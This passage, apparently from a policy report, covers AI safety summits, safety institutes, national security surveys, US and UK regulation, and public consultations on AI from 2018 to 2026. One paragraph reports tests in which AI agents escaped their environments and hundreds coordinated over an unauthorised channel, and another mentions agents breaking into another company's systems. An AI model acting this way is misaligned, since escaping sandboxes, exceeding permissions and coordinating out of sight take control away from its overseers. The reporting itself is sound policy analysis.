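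Greenblatt's estimate doesn't separate the two well either. A slowdown lowers the risk partly by giving researchers time to finish technical work and companies time to apply it, so some of the fall from 45% to 7% comes from research. Bengio and colleagues also link the two, since they want governments to make companies disclose more so that scientists have something to study. Even *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* acknowledges that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, and that more research is the right response to open questions such as whether AI systems can feel.

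Word counts are poor evidence that a group is unfamiliar with an idea. A group that wrote to the United Nations about cyberattacks may have heard of AI takeovers and found them unlikely, or it may have called them "loss of control". It was also hard to tell unfamiliarity from disagreement in Field's survey of AI experts.

Persuasion is slow even when people do it well. The essay's author cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, one of the best methods known, shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. He or she concludes that policymakers need to hear the same message many times from different people, and that funders should stop treating this repetition as waste. That may be right, but it makes advocacy expensive. O'Brien and colleagues asked their experts what another $10 million would do for each kind of research, but the essay has no comparable estimate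 for advocacy.

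## Government priorities since 2023

Heads of government began to talk publicly about catastrophic risk from AI in 2023, a few months after the extinction statement. Over the next three years, their governments held four summits, founded safety institutes, renamed some of them, and funded much research on hacking, weapons and the control of AI systems. The British and American governments also directed their institutes away from work on bias. At the start of December 2026, neither country had a national law on the safety of frontier models.

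### Bletchley and the first institutes

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The declaration also mentions fairness, bias and privacy, but only one of the summit's four round tables on risk was about AI's effects on society. The other three covered misuse, unpredictable advances in ability and loss of control.

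The British government had given £100 million to a taskforce on frontier AI that spring, and it now turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Britain's minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan (2026), describes the institute's job as studying what the most advanced systems can do, working with developers to make them more secure before release, and giving ministers independent evidence. The United States announced its own institute during the summit, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but Congress allowed it no more than $10 million for 2024. Neither institute could force a company to hand over a model, but some companies cooperated. In November 2024 the two institutes published the results of a joint pre-release test of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

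President Biden had gone further two days before the summit. He used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to require companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. Officials needed a threshold they could define before anyone built the model, and companies can count operations, although the count doesn't measure danger.

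The distraction argument also came up around the summit. More than 100 trade unions, charities and researchers complained in an open letter that the organisers had excluded the workers and communities most affected by AI. Vice President Kamala Harris made a similar point in London on the summit's first day. She asked whether, when an old man loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm, that is not "existential for him".

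### Seoul

The main result of the second summit, held in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, was a promise by 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, to publish safety frameworks before the next summit. In its framework, each company would set its own thresholds for intolerable risk, and it would not develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risks below them. No government could punish a company for ignoring its thresholds. Four more companies signed later. By March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, had counted 12 published frameworks from the 20 signatories.

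Ten countries and the European Union also agreed to link their institutes in a network. China, which had signed the Bletchley Declaration, did not join. Britain offered £8.5 million in grants for research on how society can withstand AI's failures and misuse, two years before the Singapore agenda made societal resilience one of its four areas. At the network's first meeting, in San Francisco that November, governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated images, audio and text.

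### How researchers' findings reach ministers

Governments at Bletchley also asked Yoshua Bengio to lead a review of the science, which became the International AI Safety Report. An interim version came out just before the Seoul summit. The first full edition followed in January 2025, before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, before the New Delhi summit, so ministers had a recent summary at each of these summits.

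About 100 independent experts read the research and write the report. A panel of experts nominated by some 30 countries and several international bodies then comments on the draft, and Bengio and the writers decide what to change. Governments can therefore object to a finding but can't remove it, whereas they approve the summaries of the United Nations' climate reports line by line. The writers set out what AI can do, what the risks are, how well the known safeguards work and where experts disagree, but they make no policy recommendations.

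The 2025 edition introduced the term "evidence dilemma" for a problem ministers already had. Rules made before the evidence on a danger is solid may be useless or unnecessary, but if ministers wait, an AI system may acquire a dangerous ability, perhaps within months, and society will have no defence ready. The report can reduce the uncertainty, but it leaves the decision to ministers.

The list of risks became shorter between the two editions.

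| Kind of risk | Topics in January 2025 | Topics in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | Much the same |
| Malfunctions | Unreliability, bias, loss of control | Unreliability, loss of control |
| Effects on society | Jobs, unequal access to AI research, concentrated markets, environment, privacy, copyright | Jobs, human autonomy |

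The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks", its term for those that arise as general-purpose AI becomes more capable. This limit is reasonable if another body informs ministers about the rest. But a minister who relied on this report alone would find no section on bias, privacy or the environment, which are among the main subjects of AI ethics research.

No one is obliged to act on the International AI Safety Report. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, a witness complained that the British government had no plans to address the broad range of current risks set out in "their own International AI Safety Report". Time magazine reported that the United States, which took part in the first edition, did not back the second.

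### Paris and the new names

Both countries that had founded institutes at Bletchley had new governments by the time France held the third summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. France called it the AI Action Summit, and much of the news from it was about investment. President Macron announced €109 billion for French AI, mostly private, and the European Commission said it would try to raise €200 billion across Europe. US Vice President JD Vance told the audience that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety".

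About 60 countries, this time including China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. In the same week, the European Commission dropped a proposed directive that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue.

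Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech", and added a team to study how criminals use AI. Much of the institute's earlier work continued. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, which offered £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control and acting as people intend.

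The American changes went further. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, so companies no longer had to report their largest training runs. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of the institute's outside partners, and had asked them to reduce "ideological bias" instead. In June the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In its AI Action Plan, published in July, the administration told NIST to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. But it also called for research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and robustness, and told the renamed center to test frontier models for threats to national security.

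Technical safety research therefore lost the label "safety" but kept many of its topics, because a defence ministry also wants to know whether a model can help somebody build a weapon or break into a network. The experts in O'Brien and colleagues' study had ranked tests for these abilities near the top of their list. AI ethics researchers had no comparable ally, because a government that cared mainly about security and growth had little interest in studies of biased hiring software.

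### New Delhi

India hosted the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. Its themes were people, the planet and progress, and the hosts were particularly interested in who would get access to computing power and whether AI would work in languages other than English. The United States, Britain, China and more than 80 other countries and organisations endorsed the final declaration, which was entirely voluntary. Leading companies promised to share anonymised statistics on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. These promises could help people whom earlier summits had neglected, but they would not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

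Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The network of institutes had changed its name two months earlier and now describes its work as measurement, evaluation and science. The British institute's alignment fund had grown to £27 million by then, partly through contributions from OpenAI and Microsoft.

### What shapes a minister's priorities

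The research a government asks for depends largely on its legal powers. The British institute can test a model only if the company lets it, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release, or that anything will be done if the institute and the company disagree about safety. Most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. A ministry in this position will naturally ask for research it can do by itself or with a willing company, such as tests, advice and defences against hackers. The European Union has more power over the same firms because its AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess severe risks and report serious incidents.

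A change of government can also alter priorities without producing a law. The law firm Wiggin reported that in 2023 a committee of MPs wanted the Conservative government to introduce AI legislation that November, its last chance before the general election. The government did not introduce any. Labour then won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies making the most powerful models. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025), the new government agreed in January 2025 that legislation was required and said it would "shortly" consult on it. The witness who complained about the safety report also said that the consultation was late and that ministers meant the bill to cover "tomorrow's models, not today's".

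Policymakers have used rivalry between states to argue both for and against AI rules. In 2023, the MPs feared that if Britain waited, American and European rules would become the default even if they were worse. Vance thought heavy regulation would kill a young industry and end America's lead. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 applies the same reasoning to weapons and intelligence, and holds that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

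A rule also needs evidence that lets officials define which systems it covers and what would count as breaking it. Tests of hacking ability provide this fairly well. Narayan told Parliament that the length of the cyber tasks frontier models can reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that rate it grows about twelvefold in 18 months, and a government could require stronger safeguards for any model that can complete tasks above a chosen length. Loss of control is harder to write into a rule because researchers have no agreed measurement that would warn of it. Bias is easy to measure, but as the COMPAS case showed, legislators have to choose between measures that conflict.

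Officials often have to get this evidence from the industry they might regulate. Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, raised a related concern in a letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a lobbying role with Anthropic while still chairing a public agency that funds AI research. She called this a clear conflict of interest and asked what safeguards the government had put in place.

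### A survey of American security practitioners

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked 111 American national security practitioners more than 70 questions about AI between 30 April and 15 July 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran the survey, and the Future of Life Institute, which had called for a pause in 2023, funded it. The respondents included former under secretaries and retired generals, and 87% worked or had worked for the American government, for a median of ten years.

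The respondents were not a random sample, because the researchers invited 350 people through professional contacts and offered them $150 each. Of those who took part, 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Colleagues who think AI is overrated were probably less likely to take part. On the other hand, the survey closed six days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, so the same people might have been more worried a week later.

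The median respondent expected AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in every field by 2032, and 80% expected it by 2035. The median date for AI that far surpasses people was 2038, though 20 respondents thought this would never happen. Asked for the three greatest threats to American security, 72% of respondents included deliberate misuse by an adversary, 51% included automated disinformation, and 39% included people gradually handing decisions over to AI.

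Some of the survey's most striking numbers changed when people talked about it. The first claim in the table comes from the Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026). The other two are remarks from the launch event that appear in Mauro's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Claim | Figures in the full report |
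|---|---|
| 33% expect AI to escape human control within ten years | The median respondent gave this a 33% probability, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75% |
| Over half put the risk of a catastrophe from losing control of AI at or above the level they would accept | 61% of the 56 people who answered both questions did so, and the questions were about any catastrophe that AI causes |
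| 70% say AI already raises the risk of biological weapons, and 33% say it will within two to three years | 33% say it already does and 37% say it will within two to three years, which makes 70% together |

The 61% figure needs the most careful interpretation. Respondents chose a range, such as 1% to under 5%, for the probability of a catastrophe, defined as more than ten million deaths before 2050. They chose another range for the highest probability that society should accept in return for American leadership in AI. By the report's percentages, about 25 of the 56 put the probability in a higher range than their limit, nine put both in the same range and 22 put the probability in a lower range. The 61% includes the nine, although someone in that group might think the risk is 2% and accept 4%. Those whose estimate was clearly above their limit make up less than a quarter of all 111 respondents.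 The others did not necessarily find the risk acceptable, since 24% of those asked about a limit said they were too uncertain to give one.

The figures also show that most respondents distinguish between a loss of control over AI and a catastrophe. Someone who gives a 33% chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, and a 4% chance of a catastrophe that kills ten million people by 2050, must think that at least seven out of eight such losses of control would not kill that many people by then.

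Only 25 people, mostly specialists, answered the questions on chemical and biological weapons, so the 33% who think AI already raises the risk are about eight people. Melissa Hopkins, of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, was struck by how much the respondents agreed. Most expected a higher risk within three years, but the misquoted version more than doubles the share who think AI already raises it. A government that believed the misquoted figure might ask for emergency controls, while the real answers better support preparing defences. Several respondents thought that growing and spreading a pathogen would remain much harder than designing one.

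Respondents wanted more of the work that the institutes do. About three-quarters thought testing and evaluation would be effective against catastrophic risks, a larger share than for any other measure listed. Many added in their written answers that the government couldn't test systems independently and had to trust the companies that sold them. When asked what kind of AI to prioritize, only 10% chose systems that are both highly autonomous and general-purpose, although the leading companies are building such systems.

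### What the United States did in June 2026

In June 2026, while the survey was still open, the Trump administration issued a presidential memorandum directing the Pentagon to adopt frontier models faster and rewrite its policy on autonomous weapons. It also issued an executive order for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly disclaimed any licensing requirement.

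On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Export controls let the department forbid a company to supply a technology to foreigners without permission. A company that serves customers worldwide over the internet can't easily comply without withdrawing the product for everyone. Anthropic's models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

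Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) that the result is a licensing system in practice. This is persuasive, because a company may decline to show its model to the government but now knows that the government can take the model off the market for weeks. In Paris, the administration had dismissed concerns about safety, yet it stopped the release of a model, which Biden's order never did.

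People who fear catastrophe might welcome this, whatever the motive. But under a licensing law, a company would normally know which tests its model has to pass and how to appeal. These criteria are not public, and The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outside researchers therefore can't check whether the government's tests measure anything useful, and a company can't be sure that its rivals are treated the same way.

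Members of Congress were more concerned with the government's own use of AI. Talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon broke down early in 2026 because the company refused to let its models choose targets for autonomous weapons or carry out mass surveillance of Americans. Within a few months, members had introduced three bills to put similar limits into law. In July the Senate's armed services committee approved a ban on letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon, but left out a proposal to ban its use in nuclear targeting as well. Among the security practitioners, 96% said that a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, but only 52% wanted to prohibit the use of AI in mass surveillance.

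### Britain's committees and its ministers

In Britain the main disagreement has been between ministers and committees of Parliament. The Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026, after an inquiry of more than a year. The committee, which has members from both Houses, was concerned with people AI is harming now. Its examples include sexual deepfakes of women and girls, prisoner-profiling software that affects ethnic minorities most, programs that flag workers for discipline without good reason, and facial recognition in public places. It acknowledged that the government had taken important steps on national security.

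The Joint Committee on Human Rights' main legal complaint is that British law mostly applies when somebody uses an AI system, not when somebody designs it. If a council buys a program to screen benefit claims and the program is unfair to disabled people, the council is responsible, although it can't see how the program works and the developer may have passed on its liability in the contract. The claimant may not know a program was involved. The committee would give everyone in the supply chain duties according to their role, and create a single regulator with power to impose penalties. *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), a summary of the committee's proposals, adds that some uses should be illegal and that other high-risk systems should need approval before release.

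The committee went beyond the subjects of AI ethics research. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* lists the development of very powerful systems, such as artificial general intelligence, among the things the committee would prohibit.

Some regulators were less enthusiastic, telling the committee in February that the greatest obstacle was a lack of resources and that legal powers alone would not solve the problem, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. At least 13 regulators already deal with AI in some way. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, did not consider the problems "insurmountable under the current legislation". Regulators have an interest in asking for bigger budgets rather than a new body above them, but a new regulator with no more staff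 or money would achieve little. Their argument is weaker for harms that start with the design of a model, because more money would not give them the power to test a system before its release or to block it.

Narayan had made his statement to Parliament a week before the committee reported. It was almost entirely about security and did not mention discrimination or privacy. During tests over the summer, AI agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the British institute had gone beyond what their operators intended. Some got out of their test environments, and in one case hundreds of agents set up an unauthorised channel to coordinate over several days. Narayan announced no new law in response. He pointed to £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and the other to build a team to respond to incidents caused by AI agents. In a letter to the business committee on 23 September,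 Narayan (2026) called the safety and security of the British people the government's "overriding priority".

He also told Parliament that existing good practice would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents. He presumably meant this as reassurance, but it could equally support the case for legislation. If the measures already exist, and two leading companies and the government's own institute failed to apply them, more research is not the first thing those organisations need. The business committee drew roughly this conclusion in November, although it too was mainly worried about frontier models, not discrimination.

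| | Human rights committee | Business committee | Ministers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Discrimination, privacy and the lack of redress | Frontier models that nobody outside the company has to check | Cyberattacks, biological threats and agents that exceed their instructions |
| New law | A bill covering AI in general | An AI safety and security bill | No commitment |
| Who enforces it | One new regulator for AI | A new regulator, separate from the institute | Existing regulators |
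| The institute's role | Should have a basis in law | Supplies evidence but does not regulate | Works with companies by agreement |

The business committee identified ten gaps in British safeguards. One is that nobody has defined how much risk is acceptable. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* explains that the committee wants ministers to set the limit because they answer to Parliament, while the institute supplies the evidence and the regulator enforces the limit. At present each company sets its own limit and judges whether its models meet it, much as the companies agreed to do in Seoul.

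The government replied to the human rights committee in November. Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* reports that the government did not commit to an AI bill, a new oversight body or a legal basis for the institute, and said it would keep the present framework under review. Less than two years earlier, it had agreed that legislation was required. According to TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı*, the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, said that waiting to see what happens in such a fast-moving field means noticing growing risks too late.

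Events then influenced the prime minister more than the committees had. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times as saying that AI seemed "largely peripheral" to Burnham when he took office in July. By the start of December, a cyberattack had hit the Department for Work and Pensions, and the institute had written to him about the growing risks. He took personal charge of the subject and proposed an international agreement on human control of AI, set out in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, but the institute still had no legal power over any company.

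## Written public consultations, 2018 to 2026

Governments invited the public to comment in writing before adopting many of the major AI policies since 2018. The number of replies shows only how many people wrote, though ministers like to cite it as a sign that a policy reflects what people want. Finding out whether the replies changed anything requires comparing what the government planned before the consultation with what it did afterwards.

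### From questions to a decision

Officials write the questions. They may ask for comments on a draft or a set of options, or ask open questions without proposing anything. People then have a few weeks to reply, usually through an online form or by email. Officials read the replies and code them by tagging each one with the themes it raises. Suppose an illustrator writes, "A company copied my drawings to train its model, and now my clients use the model. It should pay me or stop." An official might code this as lost income, support for payment and support for consent. The department then publishes a summary of the themes, and ministers decide what to do.

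Some of what respondents think is lost at each step of a consultation. Respondents can't choose an option that isn't on the form. A response from an illustrator who lost one client gets the same code for lost income as a response from one who lost them all. The summary covers only some of the themes, and a minister who has read it may still decide for other reasons.

The law sometimes limits what a government can do with the replies. English judges expect a public body to consult while it can still change its mind, to give people enough information and time, and to consider the answers conscientiously. These principles go back to a 1985 case about school closures in the London borough of Brent. American agencies that propose a binding regulation must respond to significant comments, or a court may strike the regulation down. Neither rule requires a government to do what most respondents want,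 and an American agency that only asks for ideas doesn't have to respond to them.

A simple test of a consultation's influence is to compare the government's text from before it with the text that followed. The next step is to check whether any changes went in the direction respondents asked for, and whether something else at the time, such as a revolt in parliament, could also explain them. The test can miss some influence, because officials may write a cautious draft when they expect protests, and a good response may persuade them to keep a sentence that somebody else wanted to cut. It also needs a first text, which some governments never publish.

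### The European ethics guidelines

In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts from companies, universities and civil society to write ethics guidelines for AI. They published a draft on 18 December and accepted comments until 1 February 2019. They received more than 500 comments and published the final version on 8 April.

| | Draft, December 2018 | Final version, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
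| Ethical principles | Five, including doing good | Four, without doing good |
| Requirements for AI systems | Ten | Seven, including a new one on society and the environment |
| Covert AI, tracking people, scoring citizens, autonomous weapons | "Critical concerns", with a note that the members disagreed about them | Still concerns, reworded |
| Long-term concerns | Names conscious AI, artificial moral agents and self-improving general intelligence | Moves such examples to a footnote, which adds that many people find them unrealistic |

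The text clearly changed, but it is hard to say why. The final version thanks the commenters without linking any change to their comments. Some commenters may have asked for less about conscious machines, or the sceptics among the 52 may have persuaded the others in the meantime.

The most important change came before the public saw anything, so it isn't in the table. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the group, described it in Der Tagesspiegel on the day the guidelines came out. He and Urs Bergmann, a machine learning researcher at the retailer Zalando, had to draw up "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. Their candidates included lethal autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, and systems that people can no longer understand or control. Metzinger wrote that the group's chair, a former Nokia executive, gently asked whether they could drop the phrase "non-negotiable".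 Industry representatives and others who wanted a positive vision then insisted on removing the term "red lines" as well. Three of the lines disappeared and the rest became "critical concerns".

Metzinger called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and the process ethics washing. He counted only four ethicists among the 52 members. He also complained that the guidelines ignored long-term risks, so his criticism doesn't belong wholly to either side of the dispute between safety and ethics researchers. This is one disappointed member's account, and he still thought the guidelines were the best basis for discussion available anywhere. But the December draft supports part of his account. The draft already used the words "critical concerns", and its note asked the public for help because the experts could not agree on that section. The published draft contained no list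 of bans for commenters to defend, so they were discussing how to word a list of concerns.

In June 2019 the same group brought back one of the red lines, recommending a ban on scoring people on a mass scale. The Commission later proposed such a ban.

### The White Paper and the AI Act

On 19 February 2020, the European Commission set out its ideas for AI legislation in a White Paper, a discussion document that comes before a law. By 14 June it had received 1,215 replies: 406 from individuals, 352 from businesses and their associations, 160 from civil society, 152 from academic institutions, 73 from public authorities and 72 from others.

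Of the respondents, 42% wanted a new legal framework, another 33% thought existing laws might need changes, and only 3% considered existing laws fully sufficient. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had promised AI legislation in July 2019, seven months before the consultation opened, so the replies supported a decision she had already made. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021.

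Face recognition in public places is a better test of the replies' influence. The Commission had considered a ban of three to five years in a leaked draft of the White Paper, but promised only a debate in the published version. Among respondents, 28% wanted a general ban and 29% wanted European rules or guidelines before anyone used the technology. In 2021 the Commission proposed banning the police from using it to identify people in public places in real time, except for purposes such as searching for missing children, preventing terrorist attacks and finding suspects in serious crimes. This was stricter than the White Paper but weaker than a general ban. The change went in the direction respondents wanted, but members of the European Parliament and campaigners had also been pressing for bans, so nobody can separate their influence from that of the replies.

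The consultation more plausibly influenced a technical matter, the definition of high-risk AI. Under the White Paper, an AI system would normally have counted as high-risk only if both its sector and its particular use were risky. Respondents asked the Commission to define such terms clearly. The proposal replaced the two-part definition with a list of uses, such as sorting job applications. This change has fewer rival explanations because few people campaign about definitions.

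Neither the White Paper nor the 2021 proposal had special rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared two years after the consultation closed, and legislators added such rules after that.

### The American request for ideas

On 6 February 2025 the Trump administration asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain, and gave people until 15 March to reply. More than 10,000 did. The administration published the comments in April and the plan in July.

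There was no draft plan to compare with the final one, as the test requires. The closest thing to a draft is the president's executive order of 23 January, which required the plan and set its aim of sustaining and enhancing American dominance in AI. The final plan follows that aim closely. It has more than 90 recommended actions but doesn't show which came from the comments.

Anthropic said that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its own submission, in which it had asked for more testing of models for national security risks, tighter export controls and faster construction of power supplies. That may be true, but the overlap is weak evidence of influence, because among more than 10,000 comments somebody will have asked for almost anything in the plan's 90 actions. Officials who worried about China also wanted export controls anyway.

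Copyright divided the respondents. OpenAI and Google wanted the freedom to train models on copyrighted work, while more than 400 people from the film and music industries signed a letter against it. The plan doesn't mention copyright, but at its launch President Trump said that AI companies couldn't be expected to pay for every article or book a model learns from.

### The European code of practice

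The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models are broad, and a voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply with them. The Commission received almost 430 replies to a first consultation in the summer of 2024. About 1,000 people then joined working groups led by 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, including Yoshua Bengio. The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, with a round of comments after each. They published the final code on 10 July 2025.

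This should be the ideal case for the test, because there are four versions to compare. One change bears directly on the dispute between safety and ethics researchers. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, one of the severe dangers that makers of the most capable models must assess. The third draft moved it to a list of risks that companies might consider. The final code names four risks that companies must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but have more freedom to conclude that their models pose none.

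Civil society groups, which were among the most active participants, objected to this change. It was in line with companies' complaint that the drafts demanded more than the law did. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, reported in 2025 that model makers had their own workshops with the chairs, while other participants had far fewer chances to speak. The Commission could defend this because only those companies would have to follow the code and they knew most about their own systems.

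The companies also had an advantage unrelated to the workshops, because they could refuse to sign the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission would have been embarrassed if no company had signed, whereas a charity that disliked the code could only criticise it.

### Britain drops its preferred option

From 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025, Britain consulted on whether AI developers should need permission to copy the books, pictures and songs that their models learn from. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a progress statement by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, lists four options and gives the support for each among the 10,112 people and organisations who used the online form.

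| Option | Support | Government's position in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the law alone | 7% | In effect for now |
| Require a licence in all cases | 88% | Not adopted |
| Let developers copy works freely | 0.5% | Not adopted |
| Let developers copy works unless the owner opts out | 3% | Preferred in 2024, no longer preferred |

The remaining 1.5% chose none of them. Across all replies, including those sent by email, over 3,000 used template letters or answers from organisations. These don't explain the strong support for licences, because even if all 3,000 came through the online form and supported licences, more than 80% of the other online respondents still did too.

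Leaving aside template responses, most respondents came from the creative industries, which stood to lose income, so the 88% figure is not an estimate of British opinion. Most technology companies that replied preferred one of the two options that would allow freer copying.

On 18 March 2026 the UK government announced that the opt-out was no longer its preferred option. Its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave three reasons: the strong views in the consultation, gaps in the evidence, and rapid change in AI and in other countries' laws. Many artists thought an opt-out would be impractical. Some AI developers also disliked it, because it would still have left Britain with stricter rules than its competitors.

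This case comes closest to passing the test. The government stated a preference, most respondents rejected it, and the government then abandoned it, citing their views. But Parliament had pushed in the same direction. Mishcon de Reya's *Government publishes progress report on copyright and AI*, a law firm's summary, describes a long struggle between the two Houses over copyright amendments to a data bill, which ended in a compromise requiring ministers to publish an economic assessment and a report by 18 March 2026. The 88% figure appeared only in December 2025, after that struggle was over. By the time the report came out, ministers had also admitted that stating a preference had been an error, according to Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal*. The artists who wrote to the consultation were often the same people who lobbied the Lords, so it may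 not make much sense to ask whether the consultation or the lobbying worked.

The respondents stopped a change but did not get the one they wanted. The government said there was no consensus and that it would not reform copyright until it was confident of the effects, which leaves in place an option that 7% supported. "No consensus" sounds odd when 88% supported the same option, but it is accurate if a consultation is a way of hearing from different interests. It would be inaccurate if the consultation were a vote, which the government had never said it was.

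### Canada's thirty days

Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, opened a "national sprint" on 1 October 2025 to prepare a new AI strategy. The public had until 31 October to answer an online survey, and a task force of 28 people, many of them from technology companies and investment firms, wrote expert reports. In *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) calls this the largest consultation in the ministry's history. The ministry reports more than 11,300 participants, who gave over 64,600 answers to 26 questions, an average of fewer than six each.

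All 26 questions were open-ended, and most asked how to do something the government already wanted to do. Seven were about commercialising AI and helping Canadian companies grow, and three were about safety and trust. One asked what would make Canada's AI champions "own the podium". A respondent who thought Canada needed fewer AI companies could say so, but only by rejecting the question's premise.

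Before the month was over, 160 academics, lawyers and organisations issued a statement condemning the consultation's short deadline, leading questions and business focus, and the lack of human rights representatives on the task force. An MP later read the statement to the minister. Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, adds in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that the task force at first had no Black member, although biased AI often harms Black people, and that the government hurriedly added a law student after Black academics complained.

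Some of the critics boycotted the survey and set up their own People's Consultation on AI, which ran until March 2026. Ron Deibert, who directs the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, also did not take part. He explained in Citizen Lab's *Evan Solomon Wants Canada to Trust AI. Can We Trust Evan Solomon?* (2026) that he did not want to "lend credibility to such flawed processes". A boycott may embarrass a minister, but it also removes the boycotters' opinions from the data and makes the remaining replies look more favourable to the government.

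### Four language models read the replies

The ministry used survey software and four commercial language models to sort the answers: Cohere's Command A, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Google's Gemini Flash. The models cleaned up the answers, sorted them into themes and subthemes, and classified their tone. People checked the work at several stages, and the ministry wrote that at least 90% of answers ended up in the right category. It also consulted outside researchers, who suggested ways to look for minority opinions. Parts of the published summary paraphrase or copy the models' output.

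Scassa told the Canadian Press she would have been surprised if the government had not used AI to review the comments (Karadeglija, 2025, *Ottawa using AI to review public comments on its national AI strategy*). She considers it a valid way to find themes, measure tone and detect letter-writing campaigns. She was more worried that a model might handle polished submissions from industry better than passionate ones from people afraid for their jobs.

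An average success rate can hide this problem. If two-thirds of the answers are formal and the models sort 95% of them correctly, but sort only 80% of the informal ones correctly, the overall rate is still 90%. The ministry didn't publish separate rates for formal and informal answers. Attard-Frost points out in *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start* that it also didn't disclose its prompts, its categories or how people checked the results. Respondents had no way to keep their answers away from the models.

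Solomon defended the method before a parliamentary committee. According to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #26 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*, he said that AI did in eight days what would otherwise have taken eight months, that "real humans engaged" and that the AI summaries were "not determinative". He also pointed out that the ministry had posted the replies online for anyone to read. When an MP asked how the government knew that anonymous replies came from people rather than AI, he talked about speed and thoroughness instead. Asked how many of the 160 critics he had met, he said he didn't know who they were.

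Britain's copyright consultation drew almost the same number of replies as Canada's consultation. The British government promised that a person would read every reply without AI, and about 80 officials read them. Britain published its first results nearly ten months after its consultation closed, and Canada took three months. The British results give the share of online respondents who supported each option, but the Canadian summary gives no numbers for any opinion. They differ because Britain asked people to choose between options and Canada chose not to publish its counts. AI doesn't explain the difference, since software that sorts answers into categories can easily count them.

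### Did the summary hide disagreement?

Scassa's colleague Michael Geist compared the summary with the task force's reports, which the government had also put through its models. He accused the government of creating an "illusion of consensus" and found that the summary had softened the experts' views into a list of balanced priorities. Some of the experts wanted regulation quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow adoption, hurt Canadian firms and cover technology that Canada doesn't control. Some thought that government grants had protected companies from competition and that the government should buy their products instead. Several were alarmed at how slowly Canada acted.

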